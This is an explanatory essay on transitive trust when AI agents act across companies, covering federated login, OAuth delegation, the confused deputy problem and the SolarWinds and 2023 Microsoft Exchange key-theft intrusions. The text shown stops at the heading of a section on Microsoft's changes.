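# Transitive trust failures when AI agents act across organizational boundaries

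## How one company comes to accept another's word

In computer security, transitive trust means relying on a party one has never checked. Organization A relies on C because A relies on B and B relies on C. Companies have depended on this for decades, letting in each other's employees and software by accepting a partner's statement about who is asking and what that person or program may do. AI agents (software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf) make these chains of trust longer. An agent can hand part of its task to an agent at another company, and permission to act must be passed along with the task. The parties that the permission passes through, in order, form the delegation chain.

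In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) found that current standards work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company, but have serious gaps when the agent enters another company's systems or delegates work to agents there.

A manufacturer's purchasing department might use an AI agent to place orders. A buyer tells this purchasing agent to order 400 pump housings for delivery within two weeks. The purchasing agent sends the order to the supplier's AI sales agent, which accepts it and calls a carrier's booking service. The carrier reserves a truck and sends the freight bill to the manufacturer. The carrier has a contract with the supplier, but it reserves the truck because of a request from a buyer and a purchasing agent it has never dealt with.

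### Logging in with a partner's statement

Even before any agents are involved, the buyer probably has a login at the supplier's ordering portal without a separate password for it. The manufacturer's own login system vouches for the buyer instead. This arrangement, in which one organization accepts logins vouched for by another, is called federated identity. The identity provider is the party that checks who someone is and issues signed statements saying so. The relying party is the service that accepts those statements instead of checking for itself. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines federation as authenticating a user to a relying party that does not directly verify the user's password or other proof.

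The older of the two common standards is SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language. Its appeal, as OASIS's *Executive Overview* (2007) put it on behalf of the standards body that publishes SAML, is that users log in locally, at their own identity provider, to reach a service elsewhere. For the buyer, a SAML login runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer creates an account for the buyer and links it to a password, a security key or some other proof.
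2. The manufacturer and the supplier agree to connect. The supplier's portal stores the identity provider's name and the public key that verifies its signatures.
3. The buyer opens the portal, which redirects the buyer's browser to the identity provider.
4. The buyer logs in there.
5. The identity provider produces an assertion, a short document stating who the user is, which service may accept the statement and when it expires. It signs the document with its signing key, the secret that lets others recognize its statements as genuine.
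6. The browser carries the assertion to the portal. The portal checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and opens a session for the buyer.

OpenID Connect, the newer standard, involves the same parties, but the signed statement takes the form of an ID Token, a compact piece of data that web software handles easily. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* describes the standard as "a simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol". Usually, the browser brings back only a short-lived code, which the portal exchanges for the ID Token by contacting the identity provider directly. The portal then makes much the same checks as before. The sequence in NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* fits both standards.

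Those checks show that somebody holding the identity provider's signing key made this statement, for this portal, recently. They do not show that the buyer typed a password or that the identity provider itself used the key, since a thief with a copy could produce equally valid signatures. The portal takes both on trust. It may also trust the identity provider's statements about people it has no record of. Under what NIST calls just-in-time provisioning, a relying party creates an account the first time a statement arrives about someone it does not know, so a valid signature is enough to create a user at the supplier.

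Even the simplest login also involves a third party, the organization that first confirmed the person's identity and opened the account. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* include this organization in their list of who trusts whom for what. The relying party trusts it to have done this properly and to be managing the account. It can be separate from the identity provider, and the two usually make their agreement independently of any login. In the example, the manufacturer fills both roles, so the supplier relies on the manufacturer's personnel office to report departures as well as on its login page.

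### OAuth and permission to act

A login lets the buyer into the portal, but it does not allow software to work in the buyer's accounts overnight. Most services handle that with OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting permission. People confuse the two partly because OpenID Connect, a login standard, is built from OAuth's parts. A login identifies the user to a service, whereas OAuth gives an application a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission.

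If the purchasing agent needs to read the buyer's mail and place orders at the supplier, each service shows the buyer a screen naming the agent and the access it requests. The buyer's approval is a consent grant, and the list of things the resulting token permits is its scope. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a later extension of the standard, represents the scope as a string of short words such as "orders profile history", and each service defines its own words. Whether "orders" covers reading old orders, placing new ones or cancelling a delivery depends on the supplier's documentation, which the buyer has probably not read. In a business, an administrator can often approve an application for all employees at once, in which case the buyer sees no screen.

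The service's authorization server, which issues tokens, then gives the agent an access token to attach to each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, with no proof of ownership required. A token's scope and short life limit the damage if it is lost. The sample tokens in the OAuth extension last between one minute and one hour.

An agent that works for days would outlast such tokens, so the server may also issue a refresh token, a long-lived token that obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. Jones and colleagues describe it as suited to cases where the user is no longer present, which is normal when an agent runs overnight. A stolen refresh token can therefore remain useful long after the buyer has logged out.

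To revoke a permission, the buyer or an administrator cancels the consent grant, and the authorization server stops honouring the refresh token. An access token already issued may keep working until it expires if the service does not check each request with the server. Revocation is harder across a chain of services. Where one service has exchanged a token for another kind, the extension leaves each implementation to decide whether cancelling the original also cancels the tokens derived from it. In a 2025 white paper, South called revocation across such chains "largely unsolved" and doubted that more consent screens would help, since a person with dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day will start approving requests by reflex.

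### Acting as the buyer, or for the buyer

The purchasing agent can deal with the supplier by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, its token identifies only the buyer. The agent has whatever rights the token carries, and the order appears to the supplier to come directly from the buyer. Under delegation, the token identifies both the buyer, whose authority is being used, and the agent using it.

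A supplier that can tell an agent from the buyer it acts for can, for example, set a lower order limit for agents than for people, or block a faulty agent without locking out the buyer. When the agent impersonates the buyer, the supplier can't treat the two differently, and its logs record the agent's mistakes as the buyer's. South found impersonation common among current agents, particularly those that operate a web browser inside the user's session, and recommended delegation instead.

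Delegation is a limited improvement. The names in the token are still the issuer's statement, and the supplier accepts them because it trusts the issuer. The standard also leaves the choice of whether to issue a token with both names to the authorization server. When the sales agent then calls the carrier, it normally presents the supplier's own token, which contains nothing about the buyer or the purchasing agent unless somebody carries that information forward. The standard ways to do this are token exchange and nested records of earlier actors.

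In the plain version of the purchase, where each company sees only its neighbour's token, the checks are divided like this:

| Party | What it checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's identity provider | The buyer's password or security key | That the account still belongs to a current employee with authority to buy |
| Manufacturer's purchasing agent | That it has reached the supplier's genuine address; that the confirmation matches the order | That the sales agent will pass on correct details, and to a suitable carrier |
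| Supplier's sales agent | The token's signature, recipient, expiry and scope | That the identity provider really authenticated the buyer, and that the buyer wanted this order |
| Carrier's booking service | That the supplier's token is valid and covers bookings | That the order exists, that the manufacturer agreed to pay the freight, and that every earlier check took place |

The carrier relies on more claims than any other party and can check the fewest. If the purchasing agent misread the buyer's message and ordered 4,000 housings, the carrier would see only a valid request for a larger truck.

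### Does trust pass down the chain?

A Columbia University lecture slide, *Transitive Trust*, gives the everyday definition: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. Researchers disagree about whether that inference is sound because they define "trust" differently.

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, worked out a logic for deciding who stands behind a request that reaches a computer through several machines. Its basic relation is "speaks for". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if a statement from A entitles us to believe that B makes the same statement. The relation is transitive. If a signing key speaks for the supplier's token service, and the token service speaks for the supplier, then the key speaks for the supplier, and the carrier may treat a message signed with it as the supplier's own. A second rule, called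 handoff, explains how new parties join:

If A′ ⇒ A, and A′ states that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A.

Anyone who can already speak for the supplier can appoint someone else to do so. Lampson and colleagues concluded that an authority trusted to certify which key belongs to a party can also speak as that party, because it can certify a key that it controls itself. Similarly, an identity provider that can vouch for the buyer can also impersonate the buyer.

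In a large system with no single authority that everyone accepts, the paper's scheme requires a party to trust every authority on the path between itself and the stranger it wants to identify. A direct link between two distant authorities shortens the path but needs extra upkeep. Permissions also lapse, because a conclusion holds only until the first of the statements behind it expires. The paper suggests delegations of about 30 minutes, after which the holder has to ask for renewal.

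Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to accounts of trust in which B can add to A's list of trusted parties without A's consent, or even A's knowledge. A company in A's position cannot limit its risks because it does not know what they are. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, developed the point by separating trust from reliance. Reliance passes down a chain, so if Alice relies on Bob for some operation and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Trust involves accepting a risk for a particular purpose, and it need not pass down the chain. In one of the paper's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. But Carol would like to go out with Bob, so Alice gets worse service than he does, although Bob was honest and had good reason to be satisfied.

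Reliance also does not always require trust. Christianson imagines Bob issuing a security certificate for software based on Carol's tests. If the tests are public and Alice has the skill, she can repeat them. She still relies on Bob for the certificate, which she cannot issue herself, but she does not have to take his word that the software passed. The carrier could do something similar by confirming the order with the manufacturer before sending the truck. Few companies would do this for every pallet, which is presumably why they rely on tokens.

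The two positions are closer than they look. "Speaks for" is transitive because it covers every statement a party might make. Lampson and colleagues also allow for weaker versions limited to, say, requests to read one file, and OAuth's scopes set similar limits. Christianson's garage shows what happens when people treat a narrow trust ("Bob is honest about garages") as a broad one. Whether trust stays narrow in a real system depends on what its software accepts, and much software accepts broadly. NIST, for instance, allows a relying party to accept any identity provider that a central federation authority has approved, including providers that join later. The relying party consents to that rule once and does not approve each new provider.

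In Christianson's terms, the transitive trust that matters between companies is mostly reliance that nobody examined. The carrier relies on the manufacturer's identity provider without having decided to trust it.

### The confused deputy

Things can also go wrong when everyone in the chain is who they appear to be. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and users could tell it which file should receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted it to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user then named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating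 system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The obvious fixes were inadequate. A list of forbidden file names would need an update with every new sensitive file, and some users had every right to write in that directory. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who has no permission for the billing file cannot pass the compiler a reference to it.

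The supplier's sales agent is in the compiler's position. Its token at the carrier covers all the supplier's shipments, because it books for all the supplier's customers. Suppose the purchasing agent quotes a booking number that belongs to another customer and asks for a later delivery date. If the sales agent passes the request on, the carrier sees a valid token with the right scope and moves the other customer's delivery. Stricter login checks would not prevent this, since nobody lied about who they were. Only the sales agent was in a position to check whether the customer had any right to change that shipment.

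### How risk adds up

A little arithmetic shows why length matters. Say the carrier's booking depends on four links: the manufacturer's identity provider, the purchasing agent, the sales agent and the service that issues the supplier's tokens. Give each a 2% chance of compromise over a year (an invented figure) and assume that the four are independent. The chance that all four stay sound is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.922. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

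1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 7.8%.

With ten links, the risk would be about 18%. The Columbia slide equates the security of a network of trust with that of its weakest link, which understates the risk here, because the weakest link has a 2% risk and the original chain has nearly four times that. The calculation treats any compromise as fatal to the whole chain, so it overstates the risk if a later party does its own check. It also leaves out honest errors of the kind that lost Tymshare its billing records.

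The least reliable assumption is that the links fail independently. The manufacturer and the supplier may well buy their login service from the same vendor, and both agents may run on the same cloud or use the same company's AI model. A single break-in at a shared provider would then compromise several links together. NIST describes this problem for federation proxies, intermediaries that pass login statements between identity providers and relying parties. An attacker who compromises the proxy can get users' data without attacking either side, because all of it passes through the proxy.

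Sharing a provider can reduce the chance that any link fails. If all the risk in the four links came from one common provider with a 2% chance of compromise, the chance of any failure would fall from 7.8% to 2%. But sharing weakens the protection that separate parties are supposed to give each other. The chance of all four links failing in the same year rises from 0.02⁴, about one in six million, when they are independent to one in fifty with the common provider. A second check that depends on the same provider as the first gives no protection when that provider fails, and every other customer whose chain runs through the provider is affected at the same time.

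## SolarWinds, 2020: forged login statements

The software company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. In 2020 the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) hid a back door in Orion's updates. In some of the networks it entered, the SVR took over the organization's identity provider and could then forge login statements that outside cloud services accepted as genuine. The US government blamed the SVR for the attack in April 2021. Russia has denied responsibility.

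### The tainted update

Orion made a good target because administrators commonly give it wide privileges across a network, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The intruders had entered SolarWinds' network by 2019, possibly as early as January. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, cites the company's chief executive for the January date.

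Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, testified at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the intruders put harmless code into Orion in October 2019 to make sure it would reach the finished product. They then put a back door in updates that went out from March 2020. They altered the build process, the last stage before software goes to customers, and left SolarWinds' source code unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate, so customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

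SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised Orion update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The intruders exploited far fewer. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the response, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that investigators might find more. Some customers were out of reach, including the Internal Revenue Service, which ran Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the back door could not contact the intruders.

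About 30% of the campaign's victims did not use SolarWinds software, as senators pointed out at the hearing. CISA traced some break-ins to guessed passwords and poorly protected administrator accounts.

No government agency noticed any of this for months. FireEye found the campaign in November 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, and chose to tell the government and the public. On December 13 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems.

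### Valid statements from the wrong people

Many organizations run their identity provider on their own server. Employees log in there once, and the server issues signed SAML assertions for email, file storage, travel booking and other services. ProPublica reported in 2024 that millions of people logged in to work through one such product, Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS).

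An intruder who controls the federation server can gain control of the signing key and use it to vouch for anyone. The National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that a thief with such a key can impersonate any legitimate user the system could authenticate. CISA called the results "unauthorized but valid tokens". Lampson and colleagues had pointed out in 1992 that such a key gives its holder this power.

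Multi-factor login, which requires a code or a security key as well as a password, did not help because the identity provider checks the second factor, and the cloud service sees only a statement that the login happened. An attacker who forges that statement never has to log in. Changing the employee's password makes no difference either, and neither does a short expiry time. CISA found that most organizations let SAML tokens expire after an hour, but whoever holds the signing key can sign another.

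The intruders' activity then looked like an employee's ordinary work. CISA advised defenders to look for actions outside a person's normal duties, such as a personnel officer's account opening a database of cyber threats. Finding such actions takes good records, and what was recorded depended partly on what the customer had paid for. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2021), explained in *Questions for Brad Smith*, his written answers to the House, that the basic government licences kept audit records for 90 days. The costlier ones kept the main records for a year and also recorded when users opened or sent mail. Microsoft later gave federal customers a free year of the fuller version. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022), six agencies told GAO that they could not keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks.

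It is uncertain how often the intruders forged logins. In written testimony to the Senate, *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, Smith (2021) reported that Microsoft had notified 60 customers of a compromise and had found forged SAML tokens in 15% of those cases, or about nine. In the others, the intruders had obtained credentials by other means. Microsoft could see only traffic to Office 365, its own cloud office suite, so the figure leaves out any forged logins to other companies' services. The nine or so cases included important victims such as the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials, Senator Ron Wyden's staff told Reuters (Claims Journal, 2021).

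### Should Microsoft have warned its customers?

CyberArk, a security company, had publicly described the technique in 2017 and named it Golden SAML. At the Senate hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked Smith what Microsoft had done about it since then.

Smith replied that SAML was an industry standard, which many companies' products supported, and that the intruders had forged logins only after gaining high-level access to the victim's network by other means. Smith then listed five precautions for customers:

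- moving their login service into the cloud
- securing all their devices
- using multi-factor login
- giving each person only the access they need
- running modern antivirus software

Smith told the senators that an organization that did all five would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage. Multi-factor login cannot stop a forged assertion, but it belongs on that list because it can make it harder for an intruder to reach the federation server. Microsoft had found that most of the federal agencies it notified lacked multi-factor login. The advice to move logins into the cloud carries a risk, because the cloud provider then holds the keys, and in 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key.

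The NSA agreed with Microsoft on the narrow point. Its advisory held that these techniques alone do not amount to vulnerabilities in the design of federated identity, SAML or cloud identity services, whose security depends on the customer's signing components. George Kurtz (2021), who ran the rival security company CrowdStrike, took a harsher view in *Questions for the Record*. He had blamed "systemic weaknesses in the Windows authentication architecture". But when Wyden asked what CrowdStrike had done before December 2020 to press Microsoft for a fix or to warn its own customers, Kurtz described the company's products and mentioned no such warning.

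In a 2023 letter to federal agencies, Wyden wrote that Microsoft had known since 2017 that intruders could quietly take such keys from customers' servers, but had failed to warn those customers. He also wrote that Microsoft had afterwards blamed the customers for using Microsoft's own default logging settings.

ProPublica's investigation suggested that some people at Microsoft had known even earlier. Andrew Harris, who worked there until August 2020, told ProPublica that he identified the weakness in AD FS after a 2016 break-in at a large technology company and reported it before CyberArk published. Microsoft's team for handling security reports declined to act, reasoning that an attacker would first need access to a server on the customer's premises, and that this was the "security boundary" that mattered. Harris replied that Microsoft was selling the cloud as the safest place for sensitive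 data, although for these customers it was only as safe as the server in their own building.

As a stopgap, Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the feature that let employees reach cloud services without logging in a second time. By Harris's account, a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that federal employees would no longer be able to reach the cloud with the smart cards that government rules required. Harris said the manager also argued that the change could hurt Microsoft's chances of a large Pentagon contract and would remove an advantage over Okta, a competitor in login software. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realized that forged assertions would also get past multi-factor login, and the security team again declined to act.

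Much of this account rests on the memory of Harris, a former employee who now works for CrowdStrike, though three colleagues recalled Harris describing the dispute to them at the time. Harris also recalled advising the New York Police Department to turn the feature off, and said it agreed. A department official confirmed the meeting and told ProPublica that the department had then worked out how best to protect itself. Microsoft did not dispute the details, but told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". When members of a House committee raised the article in June 2024, Smith mostly dismissed it and complained that it had come out on the morning of the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls*.

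The claim about consensus has some support. A CyberArk researcher recalled that when the firm described its finding to a private group of security specialists before publication, they asked what the big deal was. Another part of Microsoft's defence is weaker. In February 2021 one of its lobbyists wrote to Wyden that nobody had ever used Golden SAML in a real attack, but the NSA had said publicly in December 2020 that attackers had known and used the technique since at least 2017. The NSA's statement is also awkward for the government, because it lends some weight to Microsoft's reply that intelligence agencies had not treated the risk as a priority.

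A product can be free of vulnerabilities, in Microsoft's sense, and still carry a risk its buyers need to know about. Microsoft had reasons not to insist that every customer turn off single login, which would have caused disruption. A warning would have let customers decide for themselves, and the police department's response suggests that some would have acted. Alerting attackers was also much less of a concern once CyberArk had published its findings. After the SolarWinds attack became public, Microsoft advised customers to take the step Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering its long-term alternative in 2022.

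### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The most publicized legal case over the campaign concerned SolarWinds' investors. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes sweeping allegations of fraud and poor internal controls, tied to what SolarWinds had told the public about its security practices and the breach. The suit was the SEC's first formal action against a company's security chief, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

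The SEC's case against SolarWinds ended without a verdict. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed many of the claims as too dependent on hindsight and speculation, according to Particle.news' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case Over Sunburst Disclosures*. On July 2, 2025 the two sides told the court that they had a settlement in principle, which still needed the commissioners' approval, but no settlement followed. On November 20, 2025 they jointly asked the court to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again, and the court agreed, according to the case record at NYU Law (2025).

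The SEC's notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), gives no reason except that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion". It adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the defendants gave up any related claims against the SEC, and that the agreement does not explain what had changed since July. SolarWinds' chief executive saw the outcome as confirmation that the company's staff had acted with integrity, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Others in the industry had feared that such suits would discourage security officers from writing down the weaknesses they found.

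Even a complete win for the SEC would have established only that SolarWinds misled its investors. Neither the agencies and companies that installed Orion nor the cloud services that accepted forged logins were parties to the suit.

### Two genuine signatures

Customers relied on SolarWinds' signature when they installed the update, and cloud services relied on their customers' signatures when they gave access to employees' mailboxes. Both signatures were genuine, and the software that verified them worked as designed. In each case the relying party assumed that the signer still controlled its own systems. A signature cannot prove this, so stricter verification would still have accepted both signatures.

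A better check would use evidence that does not come from the signing key. CISA pointed to the identity provider's own record of logins. Every statement a cloud service accepts should match an entry in that record, and a forged one may not. But the cloud service's records and the identity provider's belong to different organizations, and each may be unable to share what it sees. When Microsoft found that intruders had entered one federal agency's accounts, its contracts barred it from telling any other part of the government. It could only ask each victim to pass on the warning, which the agencies typically did within a day.

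## Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023: a stolen key and tokens accepted in the wrong place

The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign forged logins with keys that belonged to Microsoft's customers. In 2023 another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained one of Microsoft's own keys. The group used it to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and in 503 related personal accounts.

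The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese government. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, to investigate major cyber incidents. The Board interviewed 20 organizations for the review, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

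The intruders entered Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and opened the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the State accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June.

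The stolen key and a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens could have given the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets because each additional mailbox raised the risk of detection.

### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft ran one login system for consumer services such as Outlook.com and another for organizations, each with its own signing keys. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021.

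Regularly replacing keys, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key stays useful. Microsoft had automated rotation for organizations' keys and planned to do the same for the consumer system, whose design was more than 20 years old. Meanwhile, staff rotated the consumer keys manually and infrequently. Microsoft stopped rotating them altogether after a major cloud outage in 2021, which it linked to this manual work. Microsoft had no system to alert the responsible teams to the age of active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

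Stopping manual key rotation for a week or a month would have been understandable, because an outage hurts customers immediately, while key theft is only a possibility. The Board objected that Microsoft stopped completely and then gave too little priority to building an automated replacement.

### A genuine signature from the wrong system

A consumer key should not have given access to government mail. In its first public notice of the intrusion, Microsoft (2023) explained that separate systems issued consumer and enterprise keys, and that each key should have been valid only in its own system.

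Verifying a signature shows which key signed a token. The service must also check that the key's owner may vouch for the account (the issuer check) and that the token was intended for that service (the audience check). Without the audience check, any service that received a token could present it to another service and pose as the user.

The supplier in the pump-housing example might accept logins from 50 manufacturers, each with its own identity provider. If the supplier's portal checked only that one of the 50 providers had signed a login, one manufacturer's provider could log its staff in as a competitor's buyers. The portal also has to check that the signing key belongs to the provider for the company the user claims to work for.

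Exchange Online did not check that the key used to sign a token matched the type of account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the gap to September 2018, when the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain which key was valid for which accounts, but the library it provided for verifying signatures did not enforce the rule. In 2022 the mail system began using keys from that shared location. Its developers assumed that the library did the full check and did not add their own, so enterprise mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

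This was a small case of transitive trust inside a single company. The mail team relied on the library for a check that the library's developers had left to each application. In Lampson and colleagues' terms, the stolen key could "speak for" the consumer login system, and the mail software let it speak for the enterprise system too.

The forged tokens would have failed everywhere if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule. With a working issuer check, the intruders could still have read consumer accounts, but the Board concluded that they would not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer. An outsider without a consumer key could probably have gained little from the missing check.

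Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded in July 2023 that the key could also sign tokens for many kinds of application besides email. The Board agreed that these included other companies' applications, some because they accepted consumer accounts by design and others because their checks had similar faults. Microsoft found forged tokens only in its email services. Still, companies that had never dealt with the people guarding the consumer key were relying on them to keep it safe.

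### How the State Department noticed

On June 15, 2023, the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes, to compare each application's activity with its normal pattern. The activity could have been harmless, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

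Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. It did not discover until June 26 that they were presenting tokens its identity system had never issued.

The State Department could write its rule only because it had bought a premium licence, G5, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) credits the discovery to this log and to the department's knowledge of normal activity. The advisory adds that the log can expose activity that is otherwise hard to detect.

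Microsoft switched on fuller logging for victims once it had identified them, but it could not provide earlier records because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had taken Commerce data on June 21, but later logs showed that they had had access since June 6. British victims lacked the log too. Microsoft's early advice led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The centre spent two days gathering as many of the devices as it could, but they had nothing to do with the break-in.

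Customers needed the skill to use the log as well as the licence for it. The Board heard that few organizations examined this very large log closely, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's staff had three years' experience of investigating odd mailbox access, but a customer without the log could not have repeated their work. The Board called on cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs and to keep them for at least six months by default. Microsoft had already widened access to the logs in September 2023, according to TechTarget (2024).

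### Why customers could not fix it

If attackers break into an organization's own federation server, the organization can replace its signing key and rebuild the server. In the 2023 breach, both the stolen key and the faulty token check were in Microsoft's systems, so although the State Department could detect the break-in, only Microsoft could revoke the key, issue a new one and correct the mail software. It did so between late June and July 3.

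Microsoft told customers in July that they did not need to do anything, and for email there was nothing they could have done. But customers who had written their own applications to accept Microsoft logins could install updated libraries with better token checks.

Congressman Bacon's experience shows how little a user could do. The first message he noticed from Microsoft advised him to change his password. It looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly, but the intruders had never needed his password. A month later, the FBI told him that he had done nothing wrong and that Microsoft was at fault. Other victims had dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam, and the FBI ended up notifying every account owner it could identify.

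Government investigators also depended on Microsoft. CISA tried to recreate the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it had to rely on the State Department's logs and what Microsoft would tell it. Microsoft was reluctant to share much until it was surer of the cause.

### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. One was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it, and another was that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft. The investigation was still going on nine months after the discovery.

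Investigators' best lead on the 2023 intrusion was an earlier break-in at Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. After the purchase, that device connected to Microsoft's corporate network, and the intruders used it to access that network between April and August 2021. They searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but has no direct evidence.

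On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation. By its account, part of the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. Because of a software error, the dump contained the key. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated signing environment to the corporate network, where the engineer's compromised account could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft and called this route the most probable.

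Soon afterwards, Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct its published account. When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its reasoning would disclose legally privileged advice. It had also called the errors "not material". It published a correction on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions and as the Board was finishing its work. Microsoft still favoured the theory that the key had leaked through operational errors and that the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account.

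The errors were material because they could reasonably have led customers to conclude that Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the problem. Microsoft had hedged about the theft, but it had presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding and listed the faults involved as corrected. The Board pointed out that losing a key by unknown means is much more serious, because the same route may still be open. The Board also could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys. After a failure, a relying party has to judge whether to keep trusting an identity provider, and here the only detailed evidence came from the provider itself.

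### The Board's verdict

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Its reasons included the failures already described, the fact that a customer had to raise the alarm, and a separate Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. It compared Microsoft with its competitors, which had redesigned their login systems after Chinese intruders broke into Google and other companies in 2009. The Board also linked Storm-0558 to the 2009 campaign.

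Google told the Board that it records as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, so the system can reject it even if the signature is valid. Amazon's cloud service signs each request separately, so an intruder has no general-purpose token to steal and reuse. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so one stolen key would expose only one customer.

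This comparison rests on what Microsoft's rivals told the Board about themselves, and the list of good practices was easier to draw up in hindsight. The Board wrote that each practice would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, not that any one of them would have stopped it. Because nobody knows how the key was stolen, it is unclear whether better storage would have prevented the theft.

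The finding holds up for key rotation, though. If the intruders stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, regular rotation would have made it useless long before 2023, however they got it. They could have tried to steal its successor, but that would have created another chance to catch them. The Board's judgment that the key should have been retired by then doesn't depend on hindsight, because Microsoft had already planned to retire it.

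Google's method works only within a single company. The Board noted that outside services accepting a cloud provider's logins cannot use that provider's database of issued tokens.

### What Microsoft changed

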